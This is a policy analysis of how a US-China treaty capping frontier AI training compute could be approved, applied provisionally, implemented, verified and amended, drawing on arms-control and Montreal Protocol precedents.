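In 1972, the SALT I Interim Agreement, which needed only simple majorities in both houses of Congress, took eight weeks longer to approve than the ABM Treaty, which needed two-thirds of the Senate. Nixon had far more than two-thirds of the Senate for both agreements, so the higher requirement made no difference. Sending the Interim Agreement to both houses gave opponents a second chamber in which to contest it and an ordinary resolution they could amend.

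Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, used that opportunity. He objected to the higher Soviet ceilings and rejected the administration's argument that American technology made up for them. A press report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes his view that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers." Jackson first proposed threatening to cancel the freeze over certain Soviet weapons programmes. He dropped that idea, and the administration then supported his remaining amendment. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of long-range forces than the Soviet Union.

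The amendment did not change the freeze, so Washington did not have to renegotiate it with Moscow, but it did affect the next negotiation. American officials knew that the Senate might not approve unequal numbers again, and in 1974 the two governments agreed to seek equal ceilings.

Congress could attach a similar amendment to an AI freeze, approving a temporary limit while asking that any permanent one preserve the American lead in computing power. That would make the temporary limit easier to pass but a permanent one much harder to negotiate with China.

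### The statute on arms limits

One reason Nixon needed Congress was a 1961 law, now section 2573 of title 22 of the United States Code. The law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Policy formulation*, bars any action under an act of Congress that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through the treaty power or further legislation. The original law covered any limit on forces or armaments, but in 1994 Congress added the words about military significance, which lets a president agree to minor limits without a congressional vote.

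In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe both Moscow agreements while waiting for approval. Nixon's staff asked whether the law allowed him to make that promise without a vote. On 12 June, the Office of Legal Counsel replied in *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) that he could, although its lawyers had not seen the text of the promise and conceded that there was a technical argument against their conclusion.

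The lawyers gave two main reasons. Congress had passed the law to stop presidents from making arms agreements on their own, whereas Nixon was asking for Congress's approval. The law also allows action "pursuant to the treaty making power", which includes temporary arrangements a president makes while a treaty is pending. The lawyers also described the standstill as merely a way to stop either country from defeating the agreements before they took effect.

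That last description is unconvincing because the standstill required far more than Article 18 does. The argument about seeking approval is better, but it would help only a president who intended to ask Congress to approve an AI agreement and wanted to observe it in the meantime.

The lawyers also considered how Nixon could carry out the promise. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had already suspended work on a missile defence site in Montana, and the government could end its contracts there by paying what it owed. They thought Nixon could also refuse to spend money that Congress had provided for the prohibited projects, but a 1974 law has since restricted that power. A president could similarly cancel government contracts for large AI training runs, but a company could still do the same run with its own money.

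### Whether a training cap would fall under it

A cap that applied only to civilian companies would probably fall outside section 2573, because a commercial language model is not normally an armament and a software company is not part of the armed forces. The cap would still limit the military indirectly, since the Pentagon buys AI from these companies. But the armed forces also buy steel, fuel and computers, so if the statute covered every agreement that affected a military supplier, it would apply to much of American trade policy.

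The example agreement's cap has no exemption for governments, so it would stop the Pentagon from training its own large models for tasks such as choosing targets or attacking computer networks. No court has decided whether such software counts as an "armament", but a president would have trouble arguing that a system built to direct weapons is unrelated to armaments.

| Version of the duty | Likely to need a treaty or legislation under section 2573? |
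| --- | --- |
| Cap on private companies only | No, but companies would still need a domestic law to bind them |
| Cap on all training runs, at 10^24 FLOP | Probably, because it would stop the military from training advanced models |
| Cap on all training runs, at today's maximum | Uncertain at first, more likely as the military planned larger runs |
| Declarations of military data centres | Probably not, because reporting a site does not limit its use |
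| Non-binding promise to observe a cap | No, because it creates no legal obligation |

Negotiators could avoid the statute by exempting military AI training runs, but the exemption would ruin the agreement, because each government could move its largest runs into a defence ministry, where the other would have no right to inspect them.

A president might also argue that the statute restricts only actions taken under an act of Congress, not a promise that rests on the president's constitutional powers alone, and the wording leaves room for this argument. But that reading would defeat the purpose the Office of Legal Counsel identified in 1972, and relying on it would probably antagonise senators whose votes the president needed later. In some resolutions approving arms control treaties, the Senate has gone further than the statute and declared that it intends to consider militarily significant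 limits only as treaties. Those declarations don't remove the option of approval by legislation, but they show that some senators would resist it.

### Reporting to Congress

A president who makes an international agreement without a vote in Congress must still report it to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making agreements without its involvement, and sometimes without its knowledge. The original act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days of their entry into force.

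Congress strengthened these rules in 2022, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2023. The State Department now sends agreements to Congress every month with a detailed description of each one's legal authority, according to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*. The rules also cover some non-binding instruments, mainly those likely to affect American foreign policy significantly and those that a leader of a foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. A US-China commitment on frontier AI should meet the first test. However, the rules exempt non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding between the two militaries might never reach the committees this way.

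Reporting does not delay an agreement, since Congress has no power under the act to block one. It would be useful for an AI agreement mainly because the report would describe the agreement's legal authority. If the State Department could not identify a law that let the president limit private training runs, Congress would know early that the American promise was weak, and China might know it too.

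### Approval in advance

Congress can reduce the delay after signing by doing some of its work beforehand. For trade agreements, it has used trade promotion authority, often called fast track. Congress sets goals for the negotiators and requires the president to consult it during the talks. In return, it promises to vote on the finished deal within 90 session days, with no amendments and limited debate. Because debate is limited, a simple majority in the Senate is enough. The most recent authority expired in July 2021.

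The deadline starts only when the president submits the bill, so approval under fast track has often been slow. The United States signed a trade agreement with South Korea in June 2007, but Congress did not vote on it until October 2011, after a change of president and further negotiations. The agreement that replaced NAFTA took nineteen months from signature to entry into force, even though it passed both houses easily. Either house can also change the procedure. When President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia in April 2008 against the wishes of House leaders, the House voted to suspend the deadline.

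Congress could go further and authorise an agreement before negotiators write it. It did this for food aid in 1954, and presidents made many agreements with individual countries under that law. A similar AI law could authorise any agreement with China that capped training within a stated range, applied equally to both countries and allowed inspections. The agreement could then bind the United States at signature. Congress could also let officials adjust the cap within that range, which would avoid a new vote each time AI became more efficient.

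Nuclear cooperation agreements offer a middle course. The president sends one to Congress, and after a review period it can take effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it. Opponents therefore have to find the votes, including enough to override a veto. The United States renewed its agreement with China this way in 2015, signing it in April and bringing it into force in October. Senators who want to keep their role in arms control would be unlikely to accept this method for a cap on AI training.

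Presidents sometimes negotiate without advance approval from Congress. The Congressional Research Service lists trade deals with Japan and Taiwan in 2023 and with the United Kingdom and the European Union in 2025, some of them non-binding. Congress later passed a law approving the Taiwan agreement and setting conditions for further rounds. This worked because few members opposed the deal itself, but an AI cap might face more opposition.

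### China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

China can ratify a treaty quickly when its leaders want to. Under a 1990 law, the State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates and reviews agreements. Treaties and important agreements then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually meets every two months and decides by majority. Once the committee approves a treaty, the president ratifies it. The State Council can approve less important agreements itself. A training cap would probably go to the Standing Committee, which handles agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law or require new legislation.

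In the United Kingdom, the government can normally ratify a treaty after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, unless either house votes against it. That takes five or six weeks when Parliament is sitting and several months if the summer break falls within the period. The House of Commons can keep delaying ratification by voting against it in each successive 21-day period, but the government can override the House of Lords by explaining why it wants to proceed.

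To join an agreement, the European Union needs one decision by the Council, made up of national ministers, to sign it and another to conclude it. Conclusion is the EU's equivalent of ratification. The Council usually decides by a weighted majority, though some subjects require unanimity, and the European Parliament must consent to most major agreements. If an agreement also covers matters under the member states' control, all 27 may have to ratify it separately, which can take years.

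| Government | Quick case | Slow case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Paris climate agreement: under five months | Nuclear test ban: signed in 1996, still not ratified |
| United Kingdom | Trade agreement with the EU, 2020: Parliament passed the law in one day | Council of Europe AI convention: signed in September 2024, not ratified by October 2026 |
| European Union | Trade agreement with the UK: four months | Council of Europe AI convention: 20 months |

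Approval times vary much more within each row than between formal procedures, and a shorter procedure helps only when a government wants to finish. Britain and the EU moved quickly to meet a deadline at the end of 2020, and the British Parliament set aside its 21-day rule. China has not ratified the test ban treaty, mainly because the United States has not ratified it either.

British or European delays would not hold up the example agreement if it could enter into force once the United States and China had ratified it.

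### What speed costs

President Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement on 3 September 2016, the same day China ratified it, without seeking Senate approval. President Trump withdrew the United States, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in 2026. Critics of executive agreements see these reversals as a consequence of avoiding the Senate.

The largest statistical study of how long treaties and executive agreements last, by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, covers 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012. Nyarko tracked how long each stayed in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements, and used survival analysis to estimate the chance that an agreement still on the list would leave it in a given year. Treaties were less likely to leave than executive agreements, even after Nyarko accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president,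 and whether the president's party controlled Congress.

The finding is real but hard to interpret, because presidents don't choose the route at random. They may send an agreement to the Senate when they expect it to last or when it has broad support. The vote would then reflect the agreement's existing strength without adding to it. Controlling for the subject and the partner country only partly solves this problem, since two defence agreements with the same country can differ greatly in importance.

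Nyarko also counted an agreement as having ended even if the parties had always meant it to end. Koremenos (2019) considers this a major flaw in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*. She compared the 76 agreements involving the United States in a random sample of 234 from around the world, and found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. They were also more likely to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably.

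Her coffee example shows why a short agreement can be serious. In 1962, coffee-exporting countries disagreed about their market shares. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept quotas because the term was limited and they knew they could renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one, and cooperation continued.

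An AI cap is closer to a coffee quota than to a permanent border, because neither government can know what a 10^24 FLOP model will be able to do in five years, and each may expect its relative position to change. A two-year agreement that both countries kept and then replaced would count as a failure in Nyarko's data even though it had worked. Koremenos's results come from few American agreements, and she does not show that fixed terms would work between rivals as hostile as the United States and China. Still, her criticism is strong enough that Nyarko's result alone should not decide the form of an AI agreement.

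A Senate vote also gives only limited protection against withdrawal. A president acting alone can suspend an executive agreement unless Congress or a treaty prevents it, and in practice presidents have suspended treaties too. In 1986 the Reagan administration suspended US obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS defence treaty after New Zealand barred visits by nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships.

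A president may have to make concessions to win two-thirds of the Senate. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines whether hawkish presidents can get arms control treaties approved more easily than dovish ones. When a hawk supports arms reductions, legislators can infer that the deal is probably safe. They learn less from a dove's support, because a dove might also support a bad deal. The paper develops a formal model of this problem and tests it on pairs of major arms control treaties from during and after the Cold War.

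They found that doves can succeed about as often as hawks, but have to make larger concessions. A dovish president wins over well-informed legislators, whose support then reassures the others, by promising more military spending in areas the treaty does not limit. Obama's experience with New START fits this pattern. While the Senate considered the treaty, his administration raised its planned spending on the nuclear weapons complex to about $85 billion over ten years. The Senate then approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. It had approved President George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia by 95 to 0, although that treaty was much less detailed.

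The theory suggests that Trump could get a training cap through the Senate more easily than a president known for supporting AI regulation. Because he has been reluctant to add guardrails, senators would take his support for a cap as a sign that the danger was serious or the terms were good.

Concessions made to win senators' votes could be a bigger problem for AI than they were for missiles. Senators might demand more money for military AI or faster construction of data centres. Extra data centres would make it easier to exceed a training cap quickly, whereas extra warhead factories did not make New START's limits easier to break. Offering to fund cyber defence or the monitoring of other countries' AI projects would be safer.

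### Approval does not bind companies

Approving an agreement lets the United States accept a duty towards other countries. Implementing it is a separate step that gives officials the power to carry out that duty at home, through laws, regulations, staff and penalties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long a state can take to implement a treaty after joining it. The convention became binding on the United States on 29 April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to private companies until October 1998. The Commerce Department issued its main regulations at the end of 1999, and international inspections of American chemical plants began in May 2000. The United States had been a party for three years before it could fully meet its obligations on industry. At recent rates, AI training compute would grow about elevenfold in the eighteen months that Congress took to pass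 the law.

Some countries avoid a gap between ratification and implementation by passing the necessary laws first. According to statements the United Nations collected, Australia generally does not become bound by a treaty until it has passed any laws it needs to comply. This delays ratification but makes the commitment more credible. The United States gets a similar result for trade agreements by approving them and changing domestic law in the same bill.

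A US president could not replace congressional approval with an executive order. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when a treaty needs legislation to take effect in American courts, the president cannot put it into effect alone. In 1952, the Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Ordering AI companies to stop using their own chips would raise much the same objection.

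The government does have some powers over AI that it could use at once:

| Existing power | What it could do early | What it could not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Track and restrict advanced chips sent abroad | Limit training inside the United States |
| Defense Production Act | Possibly require reports on large training runs and data centres | Clearly authorise a ban |
| Government contracts | Require inspections or limits from companies that want federal business | Bind companies that give up the contracts |
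| Control of federal agencies | Cap the government's own training runs | Reach private ones |

Only a new law would give the cap a secure legal basis. It would have to define a training run, assign responsibility when one company rents chips from another, and set penalties large enough to deter a firm with billions of dollars at stake. It should also give inspectors access to private sites and protect the information they gather there. Congress could write most of this before the negotiations ended, because officials would need the same definitions and powers whatever threshold the two governments chose.

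China would need rules of its own, though its government already requires providers of public generative AI services to register and undergo security reviews. Even with those rules in place, local officials who want data centres in their regions might enforce a cap weakly.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but when they take control in January 2027 they will be far short of two-thirds of the Senate, so a treaty would need many Republican votes. A bill would need fewer, just enough to end debate in the Senate, but it would also need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

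Every route requires Trump's support, because only the president can negotiate and conclude an agreement with China. If he supported a cap, the new Congress might be unusually well placed to approve it, with Democrats open to regulating AI and some Republicans willing to follow their president. If he opposed one, Democrats could hold hearings and draft legislation, but the approval procedure would make little difference.

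The choice of route also affects what happens if a Congress ends before approving the agreement. Unpassed bills and joint resolutions expire when a Congress ends, so supporters of a joint resolution that had not passed by January 2029 would have to start again, under a new president. A treaty stays with the Senate until senators approve it or return it to the president, so it does not expire, but senators have no deadline to act. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty waited in the Senate from 1976 to 1990.

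Congress could begin in 2027 by passing a law that lets the government cap AI training only after the president certifies that China has imposed an equivalent limit. American companies would not have to stop before Chinese ones, which answers the most common objection to acting first. The president would need evidence from inspectors or intelligence agencies, because a Chinese law alone would prove little about what Chinese developers were doing.

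## Combining the instruments in an AI agreement

Several instruments together could bring much of the example agreement into effect on the day of signature, though no single one would cover all four duties. The largest gap would be training by private companies, which only political commitments would restrain until the United States and China had both passed the necessary laws.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide a plan like theirs among several agreements, as governments did with nuclear weapons. The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START I came from separate negotiations. Dividing the plan also saves time, because governments can accept some duties quickly while others wait for a vote in Congress.

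### Which instrument suits which duty

| Duty | What could start at signature | Legal means | Who could check it | What must wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training cap | A 10^24 FLOP limit on government runs, and a holding limit of 5 × 10^26 on companies | Provisional application for governments, matching political commitments for companies | Inspectors at government sites, otherwise intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | The 10^24 limit on companies |
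| Declarations | Government clusters, and private ones that existing powers cover | Provisional application | The other country's satellites, chipmakers' sales records | A full register down to 16 H100-equivalents |
| Inspections | Visits to government sites and to companies that volunteer | Political commitment, with companies' written consent | Joint teams from both countries | Compulsory entry to private sites |
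| Technical body | A preparatory commission that hires staff, builds the register and runs trials | A founding resolution, which states adopt at the signing | Member governments, through the budget | The power to change thresholds |

The holding limit is about the size of the largest known training run, so it would restrict companies little at first. The lower limit on government runs would cover the Pentagon, so a president would have to rely on the Justice Department's 1972 view that a standstill is lawful while Congress considers the agreement. The object-and-purpose duty would also apply.

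According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could use some simple methods immediately if governments let them in. They could visit data centres, count chips and install security cameras. Most other methods needed years of research first.

Inspectors cannot tell how chips are being used just by counting them. One promising early method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to exchange much less. If inspectors restricted the data passing in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, a site could keep serving customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see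 code. Companies might accept the restriction at sites that only serve customers, but they would refuse it wherever they were still training models under the holding limit.

The preparatory commission is the easiest part to arrange if negotiators write its rules alongside the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament's 1992 draft chemical weapons treaty, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, included a separate text establishing such a commission.

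### A timeline from signature to entry into force

Suppose the two countries sign on 1 March 2027. The agreement has the provisional application clause proposed earlier and enters into force once both have ratified it. In the fast case this takes ten months, as it did for New START. In the slow case it takes four years, slightly less than for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Binding from this date | Still only promised |
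| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | Object-and-purpose duty, 10^24 limit on government runs | Holding limit on companies, visits to volunteers |
| First declarations due | 29 June 2027 | 29 June 2027 | Register of government clusters and some private ones | Register of other private clusters |
| Both countries' new laws in force | 1 October 2027 | 1 September 2029 | 10^24 limit on companies, declaration of all covered clusters within 120 days | Inspections of private sites |
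| Entry into force | 1 January 2028 | 1 March 2031 | All four duties | Nothing |

Only promises would restrain private training for seven months in the fast case and two and a half years in the slow one. Seven months is probably manageable, since few companies would be ready in that time for a run much larger than the present maximum. Over two and a half years, the holding limit would become a real sacrifice, because the largest runs would otherwise grow more than fiftyfold at recent rates.

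The clause would also bring forward the full register of chips, because the 120-day deadline would run from the date the new laws took effect instead of from entry into force. The register would be due three months earlier in the fast case and eighteen months earlier in the slow case.

In the slow case, companies in both countries would be under a strict legal cap for eighteen months while neither government had a right to inspect the other's private sites, so each would suspect the other of cheating. The two governments should therefore start inspections when the new laws take effect, as the CFE members did when they provisionally applied their whole treaty in 1992. If they won't accept inspections that early, they should keep the holding limit until they do.

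Provisional application would last twelve months at a time, so the slow case would need three renewals. The second would fall on 1 March 2029, forty days after a new American president took office. An administration that had not yet settled its policy might let the arrangement lapse to keep its options open. Negotiators could avoid this by making the first period eighteen months, which would move later renewals to September.

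One benefit of a long wait would be better verification. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records or limits what the chip does, and resists tampering. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Such devices might be ready before entry into force in the slow case, but in the fast case human inspectors would have to do most of the verification.

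### Where the MIRI draft's stages fit

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to their agreement, in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. It includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
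3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on the problems that superintelligence would bring, including how to control it.
6. They apply the solutions and develop superintelligence safely.

The first two stages need only political commitments. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would be a modest start on the second stage.

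The ratification lag would fall between the third and fourth stages, but none of the draft's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification, entry into force or provisional application. Several provisions nevertheless depend on the date of entry into force, including the deadline for declaring chips and the first review conference, which is due three years after that date. The omission is understandable in a draft that concentrates on substance, but negotiators would have to correct it before any state could sign.

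An appendix on locating chips does look at the period before entry into force. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time the agreement enters into force, governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, preparing secure sites and training staff. Authorities would begin monitoring the largest clusters on the first day the agreement was in force, those above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters could take two years, although Article V of the draft requires a complete register within 120 days.

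This schedule would work better if it ran from signature. In the fast case, authorities would then have almost seven months between day 100 and entry into force to look for the smaller clusters. Existing laws might not let them search everywhere, but they could begin with sales records and the sites they already knew about.

### Changing the limits without ratifying again

An AI agreement needs a way to change its numerical thresholds, because models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable each year. Treaties usually put such numbers in a technical annex that the parties can revise by a quicker procedure than a full amendment. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes and suggest that even their thresholds might belong outside the main text.

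The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a well-tested procedure of this kind. Its main control article, set out in UNEP's *Article 2*, lets the parties adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the parties meet to consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change normally takes effect six months after the depositary announces it and binds even states that voted against it.

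The parties have used this procedure repeatedly. Adjustments they adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). An earlier set, from November 1992, took about ten months to take effect, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement could similarly use a quick procedure to change the training cap and require a fresh ratification for a new kind of limit, such as one on running existing models.

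The Chemical Weapons Convention separates technical changes from amendments more strictly. An amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, according to FAS's copy of the text. Technical and administrative changes to most of the annexes need no ratification.

States first used the shorter procedure to change the convention's list of chemicals after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition that October, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021). TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that the member states approved it without a vote in November 2019. It took effect on 7 June 2020. Even this procedure took almost twenty months from proposal to effect. If the computing needed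 for a given AI capability fell by two-thirds a year, it would drop to about a sixth of its original level in that time.

The OPCW secretariat's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) reminded member states to review their own laws on the listed chemicals. The secretariat also had to work out when owners should declare existing facilities, because the convention set no deadline for facilities newly covered by a change. It settled on 2 October 2020. An AI agreement could face the same question if it lowered the limit for undeclared clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, so it should specify in advance how long owners would have to declare them.

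| Procedure | Who decides | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | All parties, by consensus or a special majority | Normally six months after notice |
| Technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention | The member states | 180 days after notice |
| Ordinary threshold change in the MIRI draft | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | No waiting period |
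| Emergency threshold change in the MIRI draft | The head of the technical body | Immediately, for 30 days |
| Amendment in the MIRI draft | The United States and China, by consensus | As soon as they agree |

The MIRI draft's procedures are much faster. The technical body would also have evidence to work from, because it could test models that developers trained within the limits and see what a given amount of computing could achieve by then.

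The emergency power needs tighter wording. The draft lets the head of the technical body "change" a threshold when inaction would pose a security risk, which presumably means lowering it, but the draft does not specify this. If the head raised the training cap for thirty days, a large data centre could finish a training run that nobody could undo. It is also unclear whether the United States or China could veto an emergency change during the thirty days or only afterwards.

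### Does this delegate too much?

Critics could object that quick revision lets officials rewrite an agreement after legislatures have approved it. A senator who voted for a cap of 10^24 FLOP might find two years later that officials had lowered it to 10^23 without another vote, with serious consequences for American companies.

American courts have shown some sympathy for this concern. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court declined to treat a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a fumigant as enforceable American law. It did so partly because letting an international body make such law would raise constitutional problems.

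The veto protects the United States and China as countries, since neither could be bound by a change it opposed. It protects Congress less, because the president's representative would cast the American vote. Congress could protect itself by approving only a range of changes in advance, as suggested earlier.

The range would have to be wide to be useful. If Congress let officials lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, those officials could offset about two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. At Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the same reduction would offset only one year.

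The objection is much stronger for the agreement's other members. Under the MIRI draft, they could recommend amendments, but the United States and China could adopt any amendment by themselves, and it would apply to everyone. Few governments would ratify an agreement that two others could rewrite. It would be fairer to let the two powers adjust the numbers but require wider consent for changes to the duties.

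The Montreal Protocol offers two models for that wider consent. An earlier version of its voting rule, in a text from UNEP, required a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals it controls. If an AI agreement counted computing power the same way, the United States could probably block any change alone. The present rule, which requires separate majorities in two groups of countries, would give smaller members more protection.

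### Temporary arrangements that become permanent

If governments can get most of an agreement's benefits without ratifying it, they may never ratify it. GATT applied provisionally for 47 years, and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty has operated for thirty years.

GATT supports this objection fairly well. It gave its members most of what they wanted, so they had little reason to revive the trade organisation that the US Congress had refused to approve. But Congress had its own objections to it, and nobody can know whether Congress would have approved the organisation without GATT. And, as Scher and colleagues point out, the 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization incorporated the provisional rules.

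The test ban is weaker evidence. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the treaty, so satisfaction with the commission can hardly explain their refusal. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when the commission's secretariat was less than three years old. Some senators doubted that anyone could verify the ban, and a finished monitoring network would have weakened their argument. The objection is more persuasive for the years since then. The United States now receives the network's data without ratifying, so a senator can reasonably ask what ratification would add. It would mainly add on-site inspections.

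These two cases are also well known because they lasted so long. By contrast, full provisional application of the CFE Treaty lasted only 115 days, and the chemical weapons commission finished its work in four years. A fair test would compare treaties that had interim arrangements with similar ones that had none, but there are too few arms control treaties to do that well.

The practical answer is to reserve some benefits for states that ratify. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The agreement could treat signatories as members for two years, then stop doing so for any that had not ratified. Losing member status would matter to most countries, especially China, which wants better access to American chips.

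The United States would need a different reason to ratify, since American companies already design most of the chips. It would gain compulsory inspections in China, and China would find it much harder to leave. A member would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Under provisional application, China could leave on sixty days' notice and keep every chip. However, ratification would also bind the United States to the stricter exit terms, and some senators would consider that a reason to vote no.

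An interim arrangement that became permanent would still be better than several years with no limits. It would do more harm if governments presented it as a finished solution and stopped working on inspections.

### The cost of complying first

A country that complies early may fall behind while its rival waits. The American lead in AI is so short that a president could not accept a one-sided pause for even the ten months of the fast case.

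A country that complies before its rival loses much more under some duties than others. If it sends its list of data centres a month early, it loses some secrecy but little else, whereas if it stops training a month early, it loses a month of progress. It therefore makes sense to begin with declarations and trial inspections, and to lower the training cap last.

If the two governments acted simultaneously, as in the provisional application clause, most of the remaining risk would be removed, although either government could deliberately delay both.

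Short renewable terms would limit how much either country could lose. The four months' notice that Finke recommends is shorter than about seven in ten of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. For the interim period, six-month terms would be safer, because a government that suspected its rival of stalling could let its own commitment lapse within six months.

Automatic lapse would go further by ending one country's duties if the other missed a step. It would work best when the step is an event nobody can dispute, such as the delivery of a register, the passage of a law or the arrival of an inspection team. If it depended on whether a secret training run had taken place, the two governments might argue about that for years.

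Negotiators could combine lapse with the automatic renewal suggested earlier for a freeze. The arrangement would renew every six months if both governments had completed the steps due in the previous term, and would otherwise lapse.

A lapse would free the country that had complied from its obligations, but that country would not regain the progress it had lost. Scher and colleagues suggest a technical remedy, in which new AI chips would stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. If one country left, the others could stop approving its chips. Secure versions could take two to five years to develop, and older chips would need new parts. A first agreement is unlikely to include such controls, because each government would also have to accept that its rival could shut down much of its AI industry.
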